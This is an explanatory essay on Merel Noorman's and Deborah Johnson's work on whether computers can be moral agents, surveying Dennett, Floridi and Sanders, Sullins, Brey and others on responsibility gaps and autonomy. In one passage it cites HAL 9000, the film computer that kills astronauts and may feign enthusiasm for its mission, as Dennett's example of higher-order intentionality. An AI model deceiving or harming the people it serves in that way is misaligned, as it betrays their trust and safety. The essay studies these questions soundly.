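# Merel Noorman on whether computers and AI systems can be moral agents

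## Who Merel Noorman is and what the question asks

Merel Noorman is a Dutch scholar of artificial intelligence, philosophy of technology, and science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how social choices shape technologies and how technologies shape social life. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), surveys how computers complicate holding people responsible. Part of it concerns whether a computer system could be a moral agent, an entity whose actions people can judge right or wrong and which, on the traditional view, they can hold responsible for those actions. Noorman has also pursued the question with Deborah G. Johnson of the University of Virginia, a leading figure in computer ethics. In their joint work, they are sceptical that machines can bear responsibility, though neither regards machines as inert tools.

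### Career and writings

Noorman took a degree in AI at the University of Amsterdam and then worked for a company whose products included facial recognition software. In an interview for Tilburg University's *Questions on rather than queries to ChatGPT* (2023), she recalled feeling that AI had social aspects she never got around to exploring. She went on to study STS and received a doctorate in philosophy at Maastricht in January 2009. In her thesis, *Mind the Gap* (2009), she examined why people so often describe computers in human terms, as intelligent or autonomous, and how those descriptions shape the technology itself.

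Noorman then began her collaboration with Johnson. Their work most relevant to this question is a book chapter, Johnson and Noorman's *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014), on what it could mean to say that artefacts (objects or programs that people make) have agency. Around the same time, Noorman was writing about military robots. She argued in a solo paper, *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), that the extent of human responsibility for a robot's behaviour results from continuing negotiation among the people involved. She and Johnson also wrote a companion piece on what military planners and engineers mean when they call such robots autonomous.

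She later became an assistant professor at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society, where she worked on legal as well as ethical questions. In the 2023 interview, she said that many countries require a self-driving car to have a driver behind the wheel who can answer for an accident. She asked whether the technology could also be liable, perhaps as a legal person, but left the question open. This question is narrower than the one about moral agency, because a legislature could make a car's software liable by statute, much as the law treats companies as legal persons, without settling whether the software deserves blame.

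Noorman is now an associate professor of responsible AI at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, where she studies how a society can keep democratic control over increasingly complex technologies, according to her profile page, *Merel Noorman*. She also sits on the ethics committee of the municipality of Enschede and on a UNESCO working group on information ethics. The university's *Responsible IT* research group still listed her as a member in June 2026. She seems to have moved to Amsterdam fairly recently, because the author note for Noorman and Verdicchio's *Computer Ethics Across Disciplines* (2025), a collection of essays on Johnson's work, lists her at Tilburg.

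### Agents, patients and the conditions of responsibility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman explains moral responsibility with the example of a bystander who sees someone drowning. We may think the bystander has a moral responsibility to jump in and attempt a rescue. We will probably praise her if she pulls the person out, and we may blame her if she refuses to help. The person who acts is the agent, the person whom the action affects is the patient, and responsibility links the two. It can mean the bystander's duty to attempt the rescue or a later judgement on what she did.

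Now suppose a camera system that watches the same stretch of water, and should alert a lifeguard, misses a swimmer. The system affected whether somebody lived, but it does not follow that anyone can sensibly blame it, or that the duty to keep swimmers safe belonged to it rather than to the people who installed it. On the traditional view, anyone who calls the system a moral agent has to accept both claims.

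Philosophers disagree about what responsibility requires, but Noorman finds three conditions in most accounts. The person must have helped cause the outcome, with some control over events. They must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences. They must also have chosen freely, which rules out cases where outside forces completely determined what they did.

Computing complicates each condition, starting with causal contribution. The designers of an automated decision system determine in advance how it will decide, rarely see the people it decides about, and may affect those people years later. Many others help build, sell and run the system, so it becomes hard to trace a harm to any one person's act.

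People know less about what they are relying on when they can't see how their software works. Judges in several US states have used programs that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they matched actual reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. Noorman sets aside whether that finding was correct. Her point is that the judges relied on the probabilities in sentencing even though they did not fully understand how the program calculated them, in part because the algorithm was proprietary.

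Her main example about freedom is public administration. In a number of countries, computers now largely handle decisions about student loans, benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns. An official who might once have let somebody off with a warning now has little room to do so. Noorman follows the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis in saying that responsibility has moved from "street-level" officials to the managers and computer experts who turn rules into code. Those people, not the computer, have taken over the decision, though it can look as if the computer has when officials lose discretion.

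In these examples, the conditions determine when a person has an excuse. They can also be used to test whether a machine is a moral agent. A computer plainly contributes to outcomes, but whether it can understand consequences is disputed. Freedom is even harder to judge, because there is little agreement on what gives it to human beings. Candidates include rationality, emotion, cognition and intentionality (the way beliefs and aims are directed at something), and some philosophers doubt that humans have free will at all. Noorman calls the freedom to act probably the most important condition and also one of the most contested. So anyone who denies that machines are moral agents because they lack freedom needs to explain what human freedom is.

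The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion. In engineering, an autonomous system carries out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods, without direct human control. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour. A junior clerk who can't send a letter without approval has very little autonomy in the engineering sense, but as much moral autonomy as anyone. Running unsupervised for a week gives a program a good deal of engineering autonomy without showing whether it has any moral autonomy. In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), Noorman and Johnson complained that debates about such robots often treat autonomy as a black box, because people use the word as a metaphor and don't examine what it stands for in a given machine.

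### The responsibility gap

An argument that the philosopher Andreas Matthias published in 2004 makes the idea of artificial moral agents tempting. It starts from the conditions of control and knowledge, under which we cannot fairly hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor foresee. As computer technologies become more complex, people are less able to control them directly or intervene. Matthias concluded that we can hold people less and less responsible for these technologies, and he called the result a responsibility gap. He was thinking of machines that learn, whose behaviour depends on more than what a programmer wrote down. Such a machine may cause harm for which no person seems fairly responsible.

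When no human qualifies as responsible for a harm, that gap does not by itself show that a machine is an agent. A flood can also leave deaths for which nobody is to blame, and we do not conclude that the river is responsible. If somebody ought to answer for the harm, the machine is the obvious candidate left, and Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took roughly this route in the same year when they proposed holding machines accountable but not responsible. But anyone who wants to fill the gap with a machine must show separately that the machine meets the conditions, or argue for different conditions.

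There is also some reason to doubt that gaps are permanent. Noorman retells a case from Batya Friedman, a researcher on values in computing. A programmer released an experimental worm, a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new at the time, and Friedman asked whether he had been negligent if he had not anticipated the result. Noorman remarks that we would not accept this excuse today, because everyone knows about worms and viruses. Whether a result is foreseeable depends partly on what a profession has had time to learn. Some gaps should therefore close with experience, though new kinds of system may open others faster.

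### How to read Noorman's views

Much of what Noorman has written about machines as moral agents reports other people's arguments. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the field. When she writes there that most philosophers would not call current computers moral agents, if the label implied that computers could be responsible, she is describing a consensus, not defending it. Her own judgement is easier to see in how she frames the debate, for instance when she says that no definitive argument exists for or against responsible computers in the future. She cites her own thesis twice, once for the difference between the two kinds of autonomy and once at the end of a passage on the drawbacks of treating computers as independent agents.

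The thesis and the 2013 paper on military robots are the best evidence of Noorman's own views. The 2014 chapter contains the most direct argument about artificial moral agency, but she wrote it with Johnson, who is first author, and readers can't tell from it which parts of the position are hers.

Her most recent statement is also co-written. She and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo wrote the *Editors' Introduction* (2025) to the collection on Johnson's work, and in its abstract they describe humans as "the only (for now) full-fledged moral agents". A parenthetical remark in an abstract is weak evidence, but "for now" is consistent with her refusal in the encyclopedia to rule out responsible machines permanently, and "full-fledged" leaves room for the weaker kinds of agency that she and Johnson had been willing to grant to artefacts.

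Noorman last revised her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry substantively on 2 February 2023. Since an archived version from spring 2020, its discussion of moral agency has gained several objections to machine agents and no new argument in their favour. She added the philosopher Carissa Véliz's view that computers may act like moral agents but are "moral zombies" because they lack sentience. She also added Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä's argument that a robot's capacities come from engineering and programming, which undermines the autonomy moral agency requires. Another addition is the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's objection that such machines may well be possible, but people can choose whether to build them and have no coherent reason to do so.

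Noorman also made smaller changes. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, had called it an empirical question whether a machine could ever make ethical judgements and justify them much as humans do. Noorman now adds that few philosophers, if any, would say the answer so far is yes. In a new note, she sets aside the debate over whether robots could be moral patients because it tends not to address responsibility. She also changed the last sentence. In the 2020 version, she ended by asking how computers affect human action and "the boundaries between computer technologies and human beings". She now ends on "where responsibility for action begins and ends". One sentence is weak evidence, but the change fits her own research, which is more about who is responsible for machines than about what machines are.

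The revision came about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the autonomous machines in the entry are still things like bomb disposal robots and driverless cars. In the Tilburg University interview later that year, Noorman raised concerns about ChatGPT's false answers, its biases and the poorly paid workers who filter its material, but she did not discuss whether it might be an agent. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences lists her talks from the autumn of 2025, which dealt with generative AI and research, AI governance, and AI in the energy transition. None of the titles mentions AI agents, which now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so readers have to infer her view of them from the older texts.

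## The case for computers as moral agents and Noorman's doubts about it

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merel Noorman reports two kinds of argument that a machine could be a moral agent. One is that a machine could meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility, and the other is that moral agents need not meet them. Daniel Dennett ties moral agency to responsibility, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate the two, and John Sullins takes a position between theirs. Noorman endorses none of these views and raises her own objection to Floridi and Sanders.

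### Machines that could be responsible

In 1981 a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan pushed a repairman against another machine, which crushed him. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), an essay that dates from 1997, the philosopher Dennett asked what a robot would need before we could call such a death murder. The law requires a guilty mind, usually a purpose or a belief, but it doesn't require the killer to feel anything. Dennett thought that some computers already had simple versions of purposes and beliefs. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He called it an intentional system, one whose behaviour we can predict and explain by attributing to it beliefs and desires that it acts on rationally. Dennett credited Deep Blue with the win because its programmers did not find the winning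 moves, just as we credit Kasparov and not his teachers when he wins.

Moral responsibility requires much more than earning credit for a chess game. A grandmaster might lose on purpose to spare someone humiliation, and we might blame one who refused to, but Deep Blue could not make that choice. Dennett argued that it would need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to have this. HAL notices that a situation is new to him, complains that he can't shake off a suspicion, and professes an enthusiasm for the mission that may or may not be sincere. Dennett thought a being could make such a statement sincerely only if it was also able to make it insincerely.

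Noorman presents HAL as Dennett's example of a computer that people could hold responsible, but Dennett's own claim is a little more guarded. He called higher-order intentionality a necessary precondition, and he also wanted a moral agent to know enough about human life to have some understanding of other people's situations. A program that talks about its own beliefs would therefore not qualify on that ground alone. Dennett also considered whether HAL might have an excuse, such as insanity.

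In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) set a lower bar for moral agency and argued that a robot need not be a person to meet it. The robot must be significantly autonomous, its behaviour must be intentional, and it must be in a position of responsibility. Sullins meant autonomy only in the engineering sense. A robot's behaviour is intentional if we can explain it only by ascribing to the robot some disposition to do good or harm. A robot is in a position of responsibility if it fills a social role with duties and seems to understand those duties.

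Noorman reports Sullins's argument that a robot would be a "full moral agent" if it could carry out a nurse's duties on its own and understood its role in the health care system. Sullins expected such robots to take some time, but he thought the modest robots of 2006 were already moral agents of a sort. He compared some of them to guide dogs, since we praise both the dog and its trainer when the dog leads a blind person safely across a road.

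An observer can check all three conditions from outside. This makes them usable but also easier to meet, because a robot that only appears to understand its duties to a patient would pass. Sullins replies that we should not ask more of robots than we can show in ourselves, and he doubts that humans have radical autonomy either.

### Building ethical decisions into machines

Engineers can work on the moral behaviour of machines without settling whether any machine could be responsible. Noorman describes machine ethics as a field in which researchers try to build computers that behave as if they were moral agents. Moor divided such systems into three kinds. An implicit ethical agent has its designers' values built into it, like a cash machine with strong security against theft. An explicit ethical agent works out what would be right by applying an ethical model, such as a utilitarian, Kantian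 or Confucian one. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, as people can. Moor advised researchers to concentrate on explicit agents without waiting for an answer about full ones.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen defended this work on practical grounds, arguing that machines increasingly act without direct human control where people can get hurt, and so must be able to weigh how their behaviour affects sentient beings. Noorman gives the example of a bomb disposal robot that has to choose which bomb to defuse first. A driverless car may have to brake for a dog and risk injuring the driver behind. At present, an operator makes such choices or a designer makes them in advance. The best reason to give machines a capacity for ethical reasoning is that they will end up in these situations even without one.

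Success would not make the machine responsible, however. A car that correctly weighs the dog's safety against the driver's may be no more open to blame than a cash machine. Noorman expects that people would still hold the designers and deployers responsible, since they chose the machine's ethical framework. Wallach and Allen themselves conceded that focusing on a robot's abilities and ignoring the people and institutions around it could make it harder to see who is responsible.

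### Mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders proposed to stop asking whether machines have minds. They defended a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They count an action as morally significant if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of such actions. They therefore devote most of their effort to defining what an agent is.

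Floridi and Sanders's answer depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. An owner may describe a car's locks, a mechanic its engine and an insurer its market value. None of them is wrong, but each has a different model of the car. Floridi and Sanders hold that, in the same way, something is an agent only at some level of abstraction. They deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, because we can compare levels and judge which serves a given purpose better.

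At the level they recommend, an agent passes three tests:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

"Autonomy" here is weaker than anything a moral philosopher means by the word. A clock that runs down changes state without a stimulus.

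Floridi and Sanders used Menace to show how much depends on the level of abstraction. Computer scientist Donald Michie built this machine out of matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. If it draws, the operator adds one extra bead of the same colour to each box used, and if it wins, three.

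If the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three distinct opening moves (corner, edge and centre), the chance of opening in the corner is 4 in 12, or 33%. If Menace opens in the corner and loses, the chance falls to 3 in 11, or 27%. If it wins, the chance rises to 7 in 15, or 47%. After enough games, the losing moves disappear.

Someone who watches a long series of games without seeing the boxes sees a player that responds to its opponent, chooses its own moves and changes how it plays. At this level Menace passes all three tests and is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the instructions sees a fixed rule for adding and removing them. The number of beads is now part of the machine's visible state, so its way of playing no longer seems to change by itself. Menace therefore fails the test of adaptability at this level and is not an agent.

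Floridi and Sanders thought the outside view was the appropriate one for most modern software, because companies bar users from reading the code. But the company that wrote a program can read its code. So on Floridi and Sanders's account, the program may count as an agent from its users' point of view but not from that of its makers, who are usually best placed to prevent harm.

Floridi and Sanders move quickly from agents to moral agents. They imagine watching two figures, H and W, at work in a hospital. Both respond to patients, decide flexibly and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One figure is a human and the other is a machine, but at this level of abstraction we cannot tell which is which. They argue that if we call the human a moral agent, we have to call the machine one too.

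One can object that this level leaves out whatever makes the human a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders answered the objection that machines have no intentions by saying that we have no direct access to anyone's mental states, and that intentions matter only later, when we ask whether an agent is responsible. They answered the objection that machines are not free by saying that the machines in question are not deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. The answer about intentions is better. At the level where we can see its beads, Menace could have acted differently only in the sense that the operator might have drawn another bead. Few people would call that freedom, though Floridi and Sanders would say that their definition requires nothing more.

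They conceded the most about responsibility, agreeing that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. But they thought it a mistake to treat all moral assessment as a matter of praise and blame. Parents correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do. When a search-and-rescue dog saves a life, we can identify it as the source of something good, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father but did so anyway, and in their view he was the source of that evil without being responsible for it.

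They called this status accountability. An agent is accountable for a morally significant outcome if it is the source of that outcome, but to be responsible it must also have the right intentional states. People can sanction a badly behaved program by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. They can also measure its conduct against a threshold. For example, an email filter might count as good if it missorts no more than an agreed percentage of messages.

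The word "accountable" may add little here. Floridi and Sanders remarked that re-engineering a harmful program is no more a punishment than building higher banks along a river that floods. Nobody calls the river accountable, so the difference must be that the program learns and the river does not. That difference is useful when deciding how to correct the program, but it has little to do with what we ordinarily mean by making somebody answer for a harm.

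### What machines may lack

Most of the objections Noorman reports are that machines lack certain capacities. They apply more to Dennett and Sullins than to Floridi and Sanders, who had already given up the claim that machines are responsible.

Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro argue that it makes no sense to hold computers responsible, because computers cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. This shows that punishing them would be pointless, but it is less clear that it shows machines can do no wrong, since a person who could feel no pain could still betray a friend. Véliz's objection is more fundamental, because she thinks a machine without sentience can only imitate a moral agent.

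Bernd Carsten Stahl objects that computers do not understand the information they process. He argues that understanding a moral statement requires sharing the form of life in which people use it and being able to take part in moral discussion. When he wrote this in 2006, no program could keep up such a discussion for long. Chatbots can now discuss a broken promise at length, but they have never depended on a promise themselves, so the objection now depends more on the idea of a shared form of life.

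The objection from programmed origins is different because it would apply even to a machine with all the relevant capacities. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä start from the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on their history. If someone secretly implanted new values in you overnight, we would hesitate to hold you responsible for acting on them, however normal you seemed the next day. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that being engineered undermines a robot's autonomy in a similar way, whatever capacities it has.

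Dennett had already rejected this kind of argument. He held that a being with an invented past, but with exactly the abilities and dispositions of a real person, should have the same moral standing. Sullins discussed a simpler version from Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot either to hold a globe or to drop it. Bringsjord argued that the program determines what the robot does, and that adding a random element would not make the choice free. Sullins replied that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people too, so by this standard we would not be moral agents either. The reply works against Bringsjord but only partly against Hakli and Mäkelä, because parents influence a child's values but cannot specify them, and the child can later revise them. How far the objection applies to a machine may therefore depend on how much of its character its makers chose, which is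 harder to determine for a system that learns.

Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis co-supervised by Véliz, that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, while a responsible moral agent is also a fitting target for judgements of responsibility. Floridi and Sanders drew a similar distinction, but Semler sets stricter requirements for both kinds. Learning and causing harm are not enough, because a moral agent must also be able to act intentionally, which requires mental states, and have some moral competence.

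On this account machines could be moral agents in principle, but Semler argues that existing ones are not. The thesis covers large language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. Semler argues that these systems have no mental states, whether mental states are internal representations or, as Dennett holds, whatever best makes sense of behaviour. This is stricter than Dennett's own view of Deep Blue. Semler also finds that the systems have only minimal moral competence, because they are not responsive to moral reasons and lack moral understanding. The thesis dates from January 2025, and its conclusions about existing systems are more likely to need revision than its account of what moral agency requires.

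Semler also concludes that handing a moral decision to such a system is wrong even when its answers are accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. Machines that did become moral agents without being conscious would still be unsuited to some roles in the moral community.

Bryson defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions", so her argument doesn't depend on computers lacking some capacity. A society could make computers moral agents by treating them as such, perhaps because that was quicker than working out which people were responsible. But it doesn't have to, because people shape both its ethical frameworks and its machines. Her objection to building machines to be moral agents gives no reason to deny agency to one that already has the relevant capacities, except that under her definition it isn't a moral agent until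 society treats it as one.

Noorman seems right not to call any of these arguments definitive. The objections about machines' capacities either depend on disputed theories of mind or describe what machines could not do at the time of writing.

### Who answers for the conditions

Critics of Floridi and Sanders, including Johnson, object that calling a program a moral agent draws attention away from the people who make and use it, even though the program remains tied to their intentions. Noorman adds an objection that does not depend on a theory of mind. Citing her 2009 thesis, she says that calling programs moral agents postpones the question of who has to account for the conditions under which artificial agents may operate.

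Suppose H is the machine in the hospital. After the patient dies, the hospital identifies H as the source of the harm and deletes it. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the hospital has dealt with the accountable agent. But someone decided that H could treat patients without a doctor present, and someone judged that it had passed enough tests. The patient's family may also be owed compensation. If the hospital installs a new version the following week under the same rules, deleting H will have changed little.

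This does not refute Floridi and Sanders. They can say that H was the source of the death and that the hospital's managers were responsible for it, because their definition of accountability leaves open whether humans are responsible. They did not regard responsibility as a redundant concept. They also had people set the tolerance against which we judge a program, so somebody has to answer for setting it too high.

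The objection is more damaging to their reasons for adopting the account. They hoped it would make people "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost" and free developers from the traditional view that a human must answer for what software does. That hope is reasonable when everyone took proper care and the harm was unforeseeable, because blaming someone would then be unfair. But in the hospital case, we can't know whether anyone was careless until we investigate the decisions that put H on the ward. If people correct the machine and stop there, they will miss the cases in which someone was at fault. The account is therefore incomplete, and anyone who uses it needs a separate account of people's obligations.

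*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, challenges the classification itself more directly. It distinguishes the user's level of abstraction from the designer's and considers a program that runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify. At the designer's level we can tell such a program apart from a human being, so the reply denies that the program is a moral agent and assigns full responsibility for its behaviour to the designer. The argument is strongest for fixed programs and harder to apply to programs that rewrite their own instructions, the kind that first made people worry about a responsibility gap.

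Noorman's question also applies to self-modifying programs. In *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), a short paper published five years after Noorman's thesis, she and Johnson accepted that people would not be able to control learning machines directly or fully predict what they do. But they thought people would still understand in general how the machines work and set the conditions under which the machines may operate. They argued that if people ever stop holding anyone responsible, it will be because people chose to trust learning algorithms and gave up the practice, not because the technology forced them to.

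That is a claim about where to look for responsibility, and it explains why a machine's unpredictability doesn't automatically excuse the people who deployed it. It doesn't prove that somebody is always to blame. Johnson and Noorman started from the premise that humans are, and always should be, responsible for what machines do, so anyone who accepts Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap will want a defense of that premise. They also assumed that deployers will understand their machines well enough to set sensible conditions. If deployers don't, they may still be at fault for using something they didn't understand, but only if they could have known how little they understood.

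## Johnson and Noorman on three meanings of agency

Johnson and Noorman think that whether an artefact can be a moral agent depends on what "agent" means. They accept that it can be one in two senses but not in a third, which is the sense that matters for responsibility. Part of their case comes from an article Johnson wrote alone eight years before their joint chapter, when she was less willing to call artefacts agents of any kind.

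### Johnson's argument of 2006

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She took the traditional account of moral agency as her standard and divided it into five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
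3. The internal states cause this behaviour, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on a patient, someone it can help or harm.

Johnson thought that computers easily meet the last four conditions. A change inside a computer can send the signal that turns off a life-support machine, for example. But she thought they fail the first because they don't have mental states, and that even if we chose to describe them as having mental states, they would still have no intending to act. Suppose John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so Johnson attributed the difference to John's intending to act, which he formed freely.

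One might reply that some computers, such as neural networks, are not deterministic either. Johnson answered that we have no way of knowing whether their non-determinism resembles ours in morally relevant ways, and she admitted that ours is somewhat mysterious. This is a fair reason not to call computers moral agents. But it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that they "are not and can never be" autonomous moral agents, because if we don't know whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike, we can't rule out that they are.

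Johnson's argument that computers are nevertheless moral entities depends on their intentionality, not on freedom. Unlike a fallen branch, a search engine is designed to turn typed words into a list of results. Johnson called this readiness to respond to input in a certain way the system's intentionality. It comes from the designer and does nothing until a user supplies the input. Acting with a computer therefore involves the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user. We can morally evaluate any of the three, though only the designer and the user have mental states.

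She illustrated this with a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. The designer and the soldiers who laid it didn't intend to kill that child, but their intentions explain why a device that explodes under anyone's weight was in the field, so the death is unlike one caused by a falling rock. Johnson said the same of a program that breaks into computers, plants worms in them and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may eventually no longer know how it gets in. In her view, this means only that they have taken a risk with something they don't fully understand, since the program still learns as its designer programmed it to.

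### Where a refrigerator ends

In their 2014 chapter, Johnson and Noorman first asked what an artefact is. Johnson's refrigerator seems to keep food cold on its own. Its thermostat detects the temperature and signals other parts to change it, so one could call the refrigerator an autonomous agent acting on her behalf. But it works only if she plugs it in and pays her electricity bill, an electrician has wired the house, and the employees of Dominion Virginia Power come to work. It would also be of little use if shops sold no food that needed refrigerating. The refrigerator is part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the people, institutions and artefacts that together make a technology work. By convention, we treat only the box in the kitchen as the artefact.

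The line is useful because people need to buy refrigerators and move them around. But it also hides the human activity the box depends on, so anyone who asks whether the box has agency is asking about only part of a larger whole. Johnson and Noorman made the same point about an aircraft's autopilot. Designers usually have it take control when a pilot flips a switch, but they could have it respond to signals from other instruments instead. In both cases, people decide how much to leave to the autopilot.

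Johnson and Noorman noted that a human pilot also functions only as part of a larger system, so this dependence can't be what separates machines from people. Their refrigerator example shows that we shouldn't credit an artefact with doing something alone, but they needed another argument to show that pilots can be responsible and autopilots can't.

### Causing, acting for and choosing

Johnson and Noorman distinguished three conceptions of agency that people often run together.

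The first meaning is causal efficacy. An artefact is an agent in this sense if it makes a difference to what happens, and a moral agent if that difference matters morally. Antiseptics and landmines both qualify, as do playpens, which help parents keep small children safe.

The second meaning is acting on someone's behalf, as a lawyer acts for a client. Johnson and Noorman drew on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described artefacts as taking over work that people would otherwise do. A traffic light, for example, replaces a police officer at a crossroads. Regulators and engineers delegate directing traffic to it by building their intentions into its design. An artefact is a moral agent in this sense if the delegated task is part of a moral practice or has moral consequences, as when a hospital machine keeps a patient breathing.

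The third conception is moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely and act for reasons. Johnson and Noorman held that morality depends on it, because there is no point in telling a being what it ought to do if it can't choose. Unlike engineering autonomy, moral autonomy also gives a being a particular status, which includes rights as well as responsibility.

They concluded that calling artefacts moral agents makes sense in the first two cases but is problematic in the third. They also rejected the view that autonomy is the only meaningful basis for moral agency, because it overlooks how much artefacts contribute to moral life. They use the term more broadly than Johnson did in 2006, but an artefact that is an agent in either of the first two senses has no rights and deserves no blame.

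### Delegating a task without the responsibility

Johnson and Noorman denied that the traffic light and the police officer are morally the same, even though the two do similar work. If the officer waves two cars into each other's path, we can ask her why and blame her if she has no good answer, but if the light shows green in both directions, we look for whoever designed or maintained it. People generally delegate responsibility along with a task when they give it to another person, but they keep the responsibility when they give the task to an artefact.

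Johnson and Noorman explained the difference with the example of a literary agent. An author may authorise her to find a publisher and negotiate the preliminary terms of a contract, but can't write down in advance what she should do at every point. She has to judge for herself, using her expertise and her understanding of what the author wants, and the two can renegotiate the goals as they go. Because she has this latitude, the author can later ask her to account for her decisions.

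A clock has no such latitude. Its hands may be off by a few milliseconds, but nobody cares. If they spin backwards, we say that the clock is malfunctioning, not irresponsible, and we blame the people who made it. Johnson and Noorman generalised that when people delegate tasks to artefacts, they have the artefacts follow well-defined rules, and the artefacts' behaviour may vary only where people are indifferent to the variation. They cited Harry Collins and Martin Kusch's work on what humans and machines can do.

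### From metaphor to status

Describing a traffic light as acting for the authorities is a metaphor of the kind that Noorman criticised in her thesis. But she and Johnson also cited the thesis for the point that thinking of a program as if it were an agent can help people explain and design it. If someone describes tax software as a personal accountant, for example, a new user immediately knows what it is for.

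The same description can hide important differences. For example, an accountant can account for her advice in a way that the software can't. Metaphors are also supposed to explain something unfamiliar by comparing it with something we understand, but we don't understand human consciousness very well. Comparing a program to a conscious mind may therefore make us feel that we understand the program when we don't.

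Johnson and Noorman chiefly rejected inferring a machine's moral status from a metaphor. Someone describes a machine as if it made decisions, then notices how much it resembles a person who makes decisions, and concludes that it has, or could come to have, a person's moral standing. In a common version of this argument, human autonomy is a series of computations, so a computer could reproduce it. Johnson and Noorman replied that the computer would only simulate moral autonomy.

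This reply assumes what it needs to prove. A simulated flood wets nothing, but a simulated addition really does add the numbers, and the dispute is over which of these autonomy resembles. Johnson and Noorman have a better reply, which is that nobody yet knows how a morally autonomous machine would work, so those who would give it moral status in advance have only the analogy to go on. They also conceded that the difference in status between humans and things has a history and could change. But such a change would affect how people assign responsibility and rights, so they argued that we shouldn't make it unthinkingly because of a figure of speech.

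### Brey's alternative

The philosopher Philip Brey preferred not to call artefacts agents. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, a chapter in the same book, Brey (2014) proposed the term "moral factor" for anything that helps shape a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A speed bump and a traffic controller are both intentional moral factors in safe driving, because somebody meant them to contribute to it. A pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental moral factor. Brey called the study of such arrangements structural ethics and meant it to supplement the ethics of individual people.

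He agreed that artefacts are not morally neutral. But he thought that calling them agents obscures what is special about human beings, who form beliefs and desires and choose to act on them, and blurs the difference between an action and a mere event. We can explain an action by the agent's reasons. A speed bump has no intentions that could explain why a car slowed down, although the traffic planners did intend it to. We can also argue with a driver, whereas we can only redesign or remove a speed bump.

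Johnson and Noorman disagree with Brey mostly about terminology. Their complaint that an autonomy-only view overlooks the role of artefacts doesn't apply to him, because he recognises that role and calls such artefacts "moral factors". His term is also safer, since calling artefacts "moral agents" metaphorically can lead people to give them the status of agents, which Johnson and Noorman warn against. But "moral factor" is less informative about delegation. Oil that somebody deliberately pours on a road is also an intentional factor, but it doesn't do a job for anyone as a traffic light does.

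### Tollon's objections

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* (2019), Fabio Tollon accepts the first two conceptions of agency and objects to the third. He argues first that "autonomous" misdescribes how people develop AI systems, even in the engineering sense. He follows Richard Alterman, who questioned the usual distinction between a stage in which people prepare a system and a later stage in which it runs by itself. If an error occurs while the system is running, its developers take it back, fix it and run it again. Its intelligence is a product of both stages, and so of people and machine together. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" does not refer to anything at the level of design, and that Johnson therefore need not worry about people confusing the two kinds of autonomy.

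The first part of this is close to what Johnson and Noorman had said about the refrigerator. The conclusion is less convincing, because a word can mislead people even if it describes nothing accurately. A system can also have engineering autonomy once it is running, even if its developers spent the previous month repairing it.

Tollon's second and stronger objection is that Johnson's idea of moral autonomy presupposes libertarianism about free will, the view that people choose freely and could not do so if prior causes determined everything they did. Many philosophers reject this view. If moral agency depends on it, we have to settle one of the hardest questions in metaphysics before we can say whether even human beings are moral agents. Tollon mentions less demanding accounts of autonomy, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act in accordance with one's aims, but he leaves it to others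 to develop one. Such an account would make it harder to rule out machines in principle.

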